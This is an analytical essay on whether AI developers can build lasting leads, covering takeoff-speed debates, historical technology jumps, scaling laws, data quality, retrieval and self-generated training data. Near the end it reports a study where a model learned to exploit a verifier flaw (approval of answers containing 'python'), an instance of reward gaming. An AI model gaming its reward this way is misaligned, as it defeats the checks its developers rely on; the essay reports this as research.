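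The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed a system that could improve itself explosively within a day. Christiano expects that a system that could do the same in a month would have existed years earlier, and would have set off the explosion first. He imagines AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that.

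He also expects heavy investment to keep the leaders close together. Leading projects have already made the easy improvements, so a single new one rarely gives any of them a large advantage. He attributes the sudden success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led. That can't happen in a field where many companies already spend heavily, and he thinks it is hard to pull ahead once investment reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

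Yudkowsky objects that a developer with 95% of a technology often gets less than 10% of its impact. He knows of no cryptocurrency that launched a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and reached a tenth of its transactions. He also returns to his nuclear reactor example. Over 10,000 rounds, a multiplication factor of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to almost nothing, while a factor of 1.001 makes it about 22,000 times larger.

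This example also illustrates Christiano's point. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, the reaction takes 693 rounds to double, while at 1.1 it takes about seven. A factor that rises smoothly has to pass through the slow values before it reaches the fast ones, but it may not stay there long. Rivals have time to respond if AI's factor rises over several years, but not if one training run takes it from 0.99 to 1.1. Christiano's argument therefore requires successive systems to be close in ability, which he expects because many well-funded developers will be building the intermediate systems.

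Christiano says a sudden takeoff becomes very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or can't, and then one day start. His view would also move towards Yudkowsky's if cumulative spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at under 10%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores within days of each other. The ability arrived sooner than Christiano expected, but no developer had it alone for long. Christiano also guessed in 2021 that the chip designer Nvidia would lose its lead, because companies such as Google were catching up quickly. Instead,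 Nvidia became the world's most valuable company. Nvidia doesn't compete to build the best AI model, but its success suggests that a lead can last despite heavy investment by rivals.

### How often past technologies jumped

Christiano says his basic argument has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined that record using 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. For example, if a technology that had been improving by two units a year gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least a century, and robust if the earlier trend was clear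 enough that the jump plainly broke it.

AI Impacts (2019) collected its 38 trends from its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, some of them prompted by a bounty, rather than sampling at random. It describes the resulting set as heavily skewed towards large jumps. Even so, only 12 of the 38 trends contained a large, robust jump, and ten events produced all of them. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate study of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12 and estimated that about four would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or 8% compared with 32% in AI Impacts' sample.

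*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines what caused the ten events. Several had little to do with progress towards anything useful. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer liked the idea, and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's view that surprises are rarer in the things people are really trying to improve.

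Other jumps came from thresholds. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919 and crossed about four times faster than the best passenger ships, so years of gains in speed appeared in the record at once. Intercontinental missiles had an even sharper threshold, because an unpowered projectile can only travel between continents if it starts extremely fast. They cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone following both range and speed could have predicted this jump.

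Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. They had a threshold too, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass. They also relied on newly discovered physics, and the United States spent about $23 billion on them in 2018 dollars. AI shares some of these features, especially the heavy spending.

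The study is seriously limited as evidence about leads because it counts only jumps equal to ten or more years of progress. It found none in image recognition or in the ratings of chess programs, but Grace mentions that chess programs were once four years ahead of trend. Among AI developers who are months apart, a four-year jump would give one of them an overwhelming lead.

Second, AI Impacts measured world records, and a huge jump in a record may leave rivals close behind, so the size of the jump is a poor guide to how long the lead will last. Several other crews were preparing to fly the Atlantic when Alcock and Brown took off. The Soviet missile of 1957 was about 500 years ahead of the old trend, but an American one flew its full range little more than a year later. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies.

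### Easier improvements for the follower

The oldest reason to expect followers to catch up is that researchers make the easy improvements first, so a developer that is behind has easier ones left and should get further with the same effort. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes AI's contribution to its own progress as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each kind of improvement. At the bottom of a curve, AI systems are too weak to help much. In the middle, each unit of intelligence put in yields more than one unit of improvement, and at the top further gains become very hard to find. AI tools do speed up research at today's companies, but *Lossy self-improvement* argues, with similar scepticism, that they won't cause a fast takeoff.

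Diminishing returns narrow the capability gap between a leader and a follower, but they don't by themselves shorten the time lag. Suppose the first improvement takes one month, the second two, the third three, and so on, and the follower starts six months after the leader. The leader has made three improvements when the follower begins. By month 21 the leader has made six and the follower five, and by month 78 the follower is only half an improvement behind, though it still makes each improvement six months after the leader does.

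The lag shrinks if the follower can copy the leader. If learning from the leader's work halves the time each improvement takes, the follower in this example makes the fourth one only a month after the leader. Followers can also catch up while the leader is stuck at the top of an S-curve, searching for the next one. Whoever finds the next curve gets a new lead, which grows fastest in the curve's steep middle part. If progress follows S-curves, gaps should therefore open and close repeatedly.

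### A fast-growing lead without any jump

The world's best AI systems can improve continuously even as one developer pulls away from the others. Suppose a follower's effective compute grows tenfold a year, while the leader's growth rate rises smoothly from tenfold a year at the start to about 32-fold after one year and a hundredfold after two. If the two begin level, the follower is three months behind after the first year, a year behind after the second, and 27 months behind after the third. A chart of the world's best system would show a smooth curve getting steeper, but not the growing lag.

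Continuous progress can also be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, which has a continuous slope. In the Tom Davidson model it describes, AI goes from being able to automate 20% of all human jobs (weighted by economic value) to 100% in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. If progress were steady over those three years, a developer six months behind could automate about 87% of jobs when the leader could automate all of them.

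Christiano argues that a leader can pull away only if something keeps its growth rate above everyone else's, and that rivals with nearly the same systems and plenty of money will find it too. This is convincing if rivals can see what the leader is doing or would soon discover it themselves. The argument therefore depends on Hanson's point that information leaks.

We can estimate how much of their rivals' discoveries developers must be able to use for leads to stay small. Suppose one developer makes two discoveries a year and each of its rivals makes one. The discoveries are all different and equally useful, and each developer can use some fraction of what the others find. The table gives the leader's yearly progress as a multiple of a rival's.

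| Fraction of others' discoveries each can use | Ten developers | Three developers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| A tenth | 1.45 | 1.69 |
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With ten developers, hiding half of all discoveries hardly helps the leader. Secrecy has to be nearly complete before the leader's extra research makes its progress much faster. Secrecy matters more when there are fewer developers to learn from, and *Lossy self-improvement* describes two or three companies consolidating control of the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

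Yudkowsky expects developers to become more secretive as the stakes rise. He argues that competitors share more when they have similar values and expect smooth rewards, as Engelbart and his fellow scientists did, and less when they think the first to finish wins everything.

Hanson's side has several replies. A company that hides its work gives up revenue it could have spent on research. A company that sells its best system shows rivals what is possible, and they can often learn from how it behaves. Secrecy also only delays a rival that would have made the same discovery anyway. These are good reasons to expect leaks from a company that depends on customers, but they apply less well to one that can fund its research from older products while keeping its newest system to itself.

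Even if discoveries spread, rivals may not make them independently. In *Foom & Doom*, Steven Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely see sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made many years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that many people can miss a good idea for a long time, though suitcases never attracted the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on AI.

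### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree about five things that determine how the gains from AI progress are divided:

1. Whether advantages in efficiency grow with scale. A rival can make up for a method that saves the same fraction of compute at every size by buying a fixed multiple of the leader's chips. If the saving grows with the size of the model, the price of keeping up keeps rising.
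2. Whether data from models and users amplifies differences. A better model may write better training examples and attract more users, whose behaviour then helps to improve it. The gains might also level off quickly, or followers might get much of the benefit by training on the leader's outputs.
3. Whether abilities appear abruptly. Christiano expects a useful but weaker version of nearly everything to come first. Yudkowsky expects some abilities to be worth little until they are almost complete.
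4. How strongly AI research feeds back into itself. Each improvement may make the next one easier to find, or it may use up easy ideas faster than better AI can replace them.
5. How much spills over to rivals, and how soon. Hanson's case depends on this more than on anything else, and a leader could decide to change it.

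## Whether better data, learning methods and retrieval give a lead that grows with scale

A better training method may save the same fraction of compute at every scale, or it may save more as models get larger. The two cases are hard to tell apart in experiments because the difference is small at the scales most researchers can afford.

### Multipliers and exponents

In the simplest scaling law, training with compute $C$ gives a reducible loss (the part of the loss above the floor) of $a\,C^{-\alpha}$. If a new method is $m$ times more efficient, it does as well with compute $C$ as the old method would with $mC$, so its reducible loss is $a(mC)^{-\alpha}$. A rival using the old method needs $m$ times the compute to match it at any scale.

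Now suppose that the new method has a larger exponent instead, $\alpha_2$ rather than $\alpha_1$. Let $C$ be compute measured in multiples of the amount at which the two methods perform equally. To match the new method, the old one needs an amount $C'$ such that

$$a\,(C')^{-\alpha_1} = a\,C^{-\alpha_2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C'}{C} = C^{\,\alpha_2/\alpha_1 - 1}$$

With exponents of 0.055 and 0.050, the multiplier is $C^{0.1}$, which starts at 1 and reaches about 2.5 once compute has grown ten-thousandfold. The table compares this growing multiplier with a fixed multiplier of 2.5, for the case where both developers increase their compute tenfold every year.

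| Years | Fixed multiplier | Lag | Multiplier from a larger exponent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4.8 months | 1.0 | none |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.8 months | 1.6 | 2.4 months |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.8 months | 2.5 | 4.8 months |
| 8 | 2.5 | 4.8 months | 6.3 | 9.6 months |

In year four, the two look the same. By year eight, a rival has to spend more than six times as much to keep up with the developer that has the larger exponent. This is divergence, but it is neither sudden nor compounding, because the lag grows by the same 1.2 months every year.

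The size of the effect depends on the ratio of the exponents. With a 10% larger exponent, the multiplier reaches 2.5 after scale grows 10,000-fold, while with a 40% larger one it reaches 2.5 after scale grows tenfold. If scale grew tenfold a year, the 40% larger exponent would add almost five months to the lag every year, which would be hard for any rival to survive for long.

### Which real improvements change the slope

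*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, is the most direct attempt to sort real improvements into these two kinds. The researchers trained small transformers, changed one component at a time (such as the optimiser or the way the network keeps track of word order) and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so together with the switch from LSTMs they gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

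They then trained three designs at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without four of the main changes made since 2017, and an LSTM. The two transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the four changes gave a roughly fixed multiplier. The LSTM improved more slowly. At a reducible loss of 3.4 it needed 7.9 times the compute of the modern transformer, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times. Combined with the exponent of 0.093 they report for their scaling runs, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.067 for the LSTM and a multiplier that grows roughly as $C^{0.4}$, which is the 40% case.

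The other scale-dependent improvement they identify is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Developers who followed the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 made their models too large and trained them on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with Chinchilla scaling, which uses about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. The two rules agree closely at small scale and diverge as compute grows, so the correction helps developers of the largest models most.

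When the gains are extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, switching from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier credited the transformer with about 20% of all algorithmic gains, or nearly two years' worth of progress. It treated the transformer's advantage as a fixed multiplier of about seven, but warned that this could understate the gain if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

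Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and they extrapolate their results across roughly five orders of magnitude in compute. They also point out that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The paper currently gives a total gain of 3,360 times. In its newsletter *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI quotes a gain of over 20,000 times from the same experiments, extrapolated to about eight times as much compute. The extra compute would explain only part of the difference between the two figures. I trust the finding that transformers have a steeper slope much more than any particular multiplier at the frontier.

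Gundlach and colleagues conclude that larger developers gain more from algorithmic progress than smaller ones. This is true, but it doesn't mean the smaller ones fall further behind in time. Suppose one developer has ten times another's compute and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. The ratio between them rises from 10 to about 25 if measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each one's performance, but stays at 10 if measured by the compute a transformer would need. If both increase their compute tenfold a year, the smaller developer is one year behind both before and after the switch.

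A steeper slope lengthens the lag between developers only while one has it and another doesn't. Every developer could learn about the transformer and Chinchilla scaling from published papers, and the post-2017 changes in these experiments barely affect the slope. Reinforcement learning might be different. Epoch AI cites 2025 work by Khatri and colleagues in which algorithmic improvements changed the slope of the training curves. Companies also publish less about this stage of training, so if any developer now has a steeper slope than its rivals, reinforcement learning is a likely place to find it.

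### How much of the progress was better data

In its newsletter, Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the training recipe for DeepSeek-V3 would be around a million times more efficient than the one for GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that gain, and Epoch AI suspects that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better data.

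*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's much stronger Qwen3. Beren says the two have practically identical architectures and training setups, but Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's data included large amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions written for training. Beren admits having no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new architectures on old and new data to see which change matters more.

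In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, the newer data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 and the newer recipes gave one of 3.7. Used together, they improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, less than the 44 times that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

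These models are very small, and Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large ones, which have enough capacity to absorb spam without losing useful material. They also think the work on recipes shouldn't be dismissed, because much of its value lay in making large training runs possible by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that small-scale experiments can't measure.

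If data explains most of the progress, whether a lead lasts depends on who can get the data. Every collection that Patel and Han tested is public, and most are drawn from the same web archive, Common Crawl. The data that companies pay for is less accessible. Beren estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply examples written by experts, each had around a billion dollars in yearly revenue in 2025, most of it apparently from large AI companies. But a rival with enough money can hire the same suppliers.

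Data also produces uneven leads. lvwerra's *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* traces language models' strength in programming to the public record of how people write software, which includes 500 million accepted code changes a year on GitHub alone. Scientists publish their results but rarely the failed experiments and discussions that led to them. A company that recorded this process in its own labs could pull ahead in research while staying level with its rivals in programming. The size of that lead would depend mostly on how long the records stayed private.

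Most estimates of efficiency can't show such differences between companies. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, for example, assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. The writer of Epoch AI's newsletter, who worked on that study, calls the assumption clearly false and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that it could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

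### Why strict filtering loses its advantage

Better data could in principle change the slope as well as give a fixed multiplier. In 2022 Sorscher and colleagues showed that if a developer could tell exactly which examples were worth keeping, error could fall exponentially with the amount of data, which is eventually faster than any power law. Gains in large-scale training have been more modest. The DataComp-LM project (Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a tenfold gain in efficiency for its own filtered dataset, but most earlier web datasets in its comparison were within a factor of three of one another.

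The advantage of filtering could also shrink, because stricter filtering leaves less data and the model has to repeat the same examples more often. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that match pictures to captions. They started with 128 million pairs from the web and kept the 10% that an existing model scored highest for how well the caption fitted the picture.

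Compute here means the number of pairs the model processed, including repeats. After 128 million pairs, the model trained on filtered data was on average 7.5 percentage points more accurate across 18 tasks than the one trained on unfiltered data. That advantage then shrank, and beyond about 450 million pairs the model trained on unfiltered data was better, because the first model had by then trained on each of its good examples more than 30 times. The best filter was also less strict with more compute, keeping only the top 10 to 20% of pairs when compute was low and 40% when it was highest.

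Goyal and colleagues explain this with a scaling law in which the exponent itself wears out. Error falls with the number of examples $n$ as $y = a\,n^{b} + d$, where a more negative $b$ means more useful data. Each time the model sees an example again, $b$ moves closer to zero:

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here $k$ is the number of times the model has already seen the example, and $\tau$ is the number of repeats that halves the example's usefulness. If $\tau$ were 10, an example would be an eighth as useful at the 31st viewing as at the first. Good data therefore starts with a steeper curve than poor data, but the curve flattens as the repeats accumulate. A developer that measured only the early part of the curve might conclude that its filter gave it a better exponent and a growing lead.

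The crossover point probably doesn't apply to language models. Picture-matching models learn by comparing examples with one another, so a pool ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons, which could delay the crossover, according to the paper. Developers of language models also rarely repeat their data more than three or four times. The reasoning behind the crossover still applies, though, and it favours followers. A published filter, or a small collection of excellent text, is most useful to a developer with little compute. The developer with the most compute runs out of excellent text first, and has to go back to material its filter rejected or find a new supply.

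### Learning more from a fixed amount of text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. After three years at those rates, a developer would have 64 times the compute and 9% more text. They studied how to train the best possible model on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute.

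They started with 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards. With the usual methods, repeating the text or enlarging the model helped for a while and then did harm, because the model began to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Two old techniques helped a great deal. The first was weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling the model's parameters towards zero. The largest models needed about 30 times as much weight decay as usual. The second was ensembling, which is training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random values, so it learns somewhat different patterns.

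The best loss from the usual methods was 3.75. With strong weight decay, the researchers estimate that ever larger models would approach 3.43, and that ever larger ensembles of ever larger models would approach 3.17. The usual methods would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That figure is partly extrapolated, but the best ensemble they trained, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, already matched what the usual methods would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

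They repeated the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens to see whether the advantage changed with scale. Suppose two methods have the same exponent and floor, and their reducible losses on an amount of data $D$ are $A_1 D^{-\alpha}$ and $A_2 D^{-\alpha}$. The second method then needs $(A_2/A_1)^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data as the first to reach the same loss, and this multiplier is the same at every scale. The fitted exponents all fell between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96, so Kim and colleagues tentatively conclude that the multiplier is constant. Such small differences could still matter over a long range, because even with identical floors, exponents of 0.23 and 0.24 would change the multiplier by a factor of about 1.5 over a ten-thousandfold increase in data.

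A fixed multiplier can still produce a very long lag if the resource it multiplies grows slowly. When a resource grows by a factor $g$ each year, a multiplier $m$ is worth a lag of

$$\ell = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

years. If compute grows fourfold a year, a method that is 5.17 times more efficient with compute puts its owner about 14 months ahead. If text grows by 3% a year, a method that is 5.17 times more efficient with text is worth almost 56 years of waiting for the web to grow.

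A rival would respond, perhaps by copying the method (which in this case is public), licensing private text, or using models to write more text, which has problems of its own. But as text becomes the scarce resource, a secret way of learning more from it becomes more valuable, and buying chips no longer fully substitutes for it. These techniques also take a lot of compute, which gives the developer with the most chips another advantage. Smaller models can get some of the techniques' benefit. Kim and colleagues compressed an ensemble of eight models into one of ordinary size and kept 83% of the improvement.

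The gains also appeared in a larger model. When Kim and colleagues gave an existing model with three billion parameters extra training in mathematics, an ensemble that used 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher than a single model that used all 73 billion with the original settings. Results like this are one reason to doubt that a shortage of data will stop progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined whether data limits could do that, such as the need for millions of recorded examples of every job, and concluded that they would only slow an AI-driven acceleration.

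### Looking things up

A model doesn't have to memorise everything it needs. In retrieval, it gets relevant text while it is answering. The basic method works like this:

1. The developer cuts a large library into short passages.
2. A separate network converts each passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a question arrives, the same network converts it in the same way.
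4. A search program finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.
5. The model receives those passages along with the question, and predicts its answer with both in view.

DeepMind's RETRO, which Borgeaud and colleagues described in 2021, looked up passages from a database of two trillion tokens and fed them into the network through extra layers. With one twenty-fifth as many parameters as GPT-3, it predicted text about as well. Retrieval lowered the loss by about the same amount in models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters.

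The same reduction in loss saves more compute when the loss is already low. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, lowering the reducible loss from 1 to 0.95 is equivalent to using about 2.8 times the compute, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.45 is equivalent to using about 8 times. If RETRO's pattern continued at larger scales, retrieval would save strong models more compute than weak ones, and a developer that refused to use it would fall further behind as its models grew.

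For factual questions, though, retrieval mostly helps the weaker model catch up. In 2024 Shao and colleagues built a library of 1.4 trillion tokens and found that performance kept improving as they enlarged it. On questions that depend heavily on knowledge, a smaller model with the library beat a larger one without it, because the larger model had used some of its capacity to memorise information that the smaller one could look up. Fang and colleagues let models search the kind of public data that developers use for pretraining (*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, 2025). On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this improved scores about as much as using five times the pretraining compute.

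More recent systems choose what to search for, read the results and search again, and here the stronger model gains much more. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving every system the same fixed set of documents and questions that are nearly impossible to answer from memory. With the same simple search program, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly and Search-R1, a small open model trained to search, answered 3.9%. A better search program raised GPT-5's score to 70.1%. Finding an obscure fact takes a dozen or more sensible decisions in a row, so a model that often makes a bad one gains little from even an excellent set of documents.

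So retrieval narrows gaps in what models know but widens gaps in what they can do with that knowledge. Neither effect gives one developer a lasting lead if everyone can search the same web. A private library might, for the same reason as private training data, and the developer could keep adding to it without retraining the model.

### A small company's tenfold gain

Magic, a small company that builds AI models for programming, reported in September 2026 that better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. According to its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic's recipe is more than ten times as efficient as those of the leading open-weight models. By Magic's account, matching the pretraining of DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about half a million dollars and takes around one fiftieth of the compute.

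Magic reported these figures itself for an unreleased model, and they vary a lot with the test and the rival. The multiplier is 12 against DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash on mathematics papers and 127 against V4 Pro on step-by-step mathematical solutions. Magic measured loss on material it had kept out of training, including its own code, and had another company, Fireworks, check the rivals' scores. The newest competitors are closer than the headline comparisons suggest. Magic credits Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 2.5 times the efficiency of Kimi K2, which would cut Magic's lead on private code from 31 times to about 12.

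Magic doesn't say whether its advantage grows with scale, but its figures suggest that it might. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 3.8 times the compute of V4 Flash. On each of the seven tests with published multipliers (three general ones, and four that break research papers down by subject), Magic's advantage over V4 Pro is between 1.7 and 1.9 times as large as its advantage over V4 Flash. We would expect this if Magic had a larger exponent. But two models from one company are weak evidence, especially as they differ in more than compute.

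Magic started behind its rivals, which matters for the gap between developers. By its own figures, its late-2024 recipe was 5.6 to 24 times less efficient than those of the three rivals on its chart, and its new recipe is 505 times more efficient than the old one. Better methods let Magic, with few chips, overtake much larger developers of open models, but did not bring it to the frontier. After a short round of reinforcement learning, its model solved 72% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all of them, presumably after far more reinforcement learning.

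Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data, which fits the idea that no single secret explains the gaps between developers. It found that many changes that improve tiny models don't help large ones. It therefore tests each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps the change if the fitted curve suggests it will help at full scale.

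A developer with more chips can do this kind of testing better. If two methods start level and have exponents of 0.055 and 0.050, the better one's reducible loss is only 2.3% lower after a hundredfold increase in compute. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide a difference that small. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, so a developer that tested only small models would discard them. Developers that can run large tests are more likely to find the improvements that matter most for large models. A lead in compute could compound this way, because more compute would raise a developer's rate of discovery as well as the size of its models.

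Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is already happening. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in small part to automation. thezvi relays the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is. Even if the curve is accurate, it doesn't show how much compute each model used, so a fixed multiplier, a better exponent or a much larger compute budget could have produced it. These explanations have very different implications for OpenAI's rivals.

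## Whether training on model-generated data magnifies differences

A developer that runs short of human text can use its model to generate more training data. This could create feedback, since a better model should generate better data, which should make the next model better still. Whether it widens the gap between two developers depends mostly on the verifier, the check used to select which of the model's answers are good enough to train on. The verifier can be a set of tests for a program, a proof checker, an answer key or another model.

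### Generate, filter, train, repeat

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the loop that most of these methods share. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The model writes many answers to each problem in a large collection.
2. The verifier scores every answer.
3. The developer discards the answers that score below some cutoff.
4. The developer trains the model on the rest, so that it becomes more likely to write answers like them.
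5. The new model starts again at step 1.

Reinforcement learning blends these steps together and also makes rejected answers less likely.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts a fraction $t$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones. If the model learns to match the accepted answers exactly, its new success rate $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{t}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

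A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4.5 in each round. The table shows two models that use this verifier.

| Round | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| 1 | 66% | 33% | 33 |
| 2 | 90% | 69% | 20 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 91% | 6.5 |

The gap in scores widens in the first round and has almost closed by the third, but the weaker model stays about 0.9 rounds behind throughout. Its first round takes it just past the level where the stronger model started.

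The lag grows if the developers have different verifiers. Suppose both models start at 1%, but the second developer's verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers instead of 20%, so its model's odds of being right only triple each round. After four rounds, the first model is right 81% of the time and the second 45%. The second developer needs 37% more rounds to reach any level, so its lag grows at a steady rate. For the lag to compound, a better model would also have to give its developer a better verifier.

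### A verifier that is only just good enough

A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often doesn't improve the model, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones makes it worse every round. If a verifier accepts 60% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, a model's accuracy rises from 30% to 51% in ten rounds. With the two acceptance rates swapped, it falls to 15%. Two developers could therefore start with identical models and almost identical verifiers, and one model could improve while the other gets worse.

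Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same threshold in GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with the others the model wrote for the same problem. They trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters to write Python and deliberately corrupted the test results. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when $t - f$ was positive and fell when it was negative. According to their theory, when $t - f$ is positive, errors in the test results only slow learning, and the model eventually performs as well as it would with a perfect verifier.

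Models can learn from very unreliable rewards if the errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one in which the rewards were reversed for 40% of the training questions. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions.

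Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In another study in the survey, the verifier wrongly approved answers that contained the word "python". After training, the model got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% when the verifier had no such flaw. A verifier's error rate before training doesn't predict this harm well, because the model comes across the mistake and then repeats it. The accuracy a judge needs for training to help can also be well above chance. In one experiment, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a model worse, and judges right at least 92% of the time made it better.

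Verifiers can also become less useful as the models they check improve. One verifier that worked without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, accepting the other 83%. Even if it also accepted every right answer, the odds of a right answer would rise by a factor of only 1.2 a round. This holds back the leader more than the follower, whose mistakes are easier to catch.

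Answer keys and proof checkers are less vulnerable to this. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10% of right answers but accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker accepted 34% of wrong ones. Anyone can download Lean, a popular proof checker, so verifiers like it do little to widen gaps between developers. A private verifier could widen them more if, for example, a company with its own chemistry laboratory could test its model's predictions in ways that rivals could not.

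### When a model checks its own answers

A lead could compound most directly when models verify their own answers, because better models might also be better judges. Song and colleagues tested this on models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They had each model write and judge 128 answers to every problem, then measured how much more accurate the approved answers were than the full set.

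Song and colleagues measured the benefit of checking as the share of errors that filtering removed. Almost no method of checking helped the smallest models, even though these models got some problems right. Among the larger models, the benefit grew with pretraining compute under some methods, such as having the model explain its reasoning and then give a mark out of ten. Song and colleagues suspect that the benefit rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

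Some of this apparent compounding may come from measuring improvement as a share of each model's errors. In the worked example, both models use the same verifier, yet the first round removes 51% of the stronger model's errors and 26% of the weaker one's. A better model can therefore remove a larger share of its errors without being a better judge. Song and colleagues found no similar trend with compute when improvement was measured in percentage points.

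They also had models judge one another, which separates skill at judging from skill at writing. Larger judges gave larger gains on the same set of answers, but when the judge was held fixed, better writers gave smaller gains because their errors were harder to spot. A developer that improves its model changes both skills at once, and their effects work against each other.

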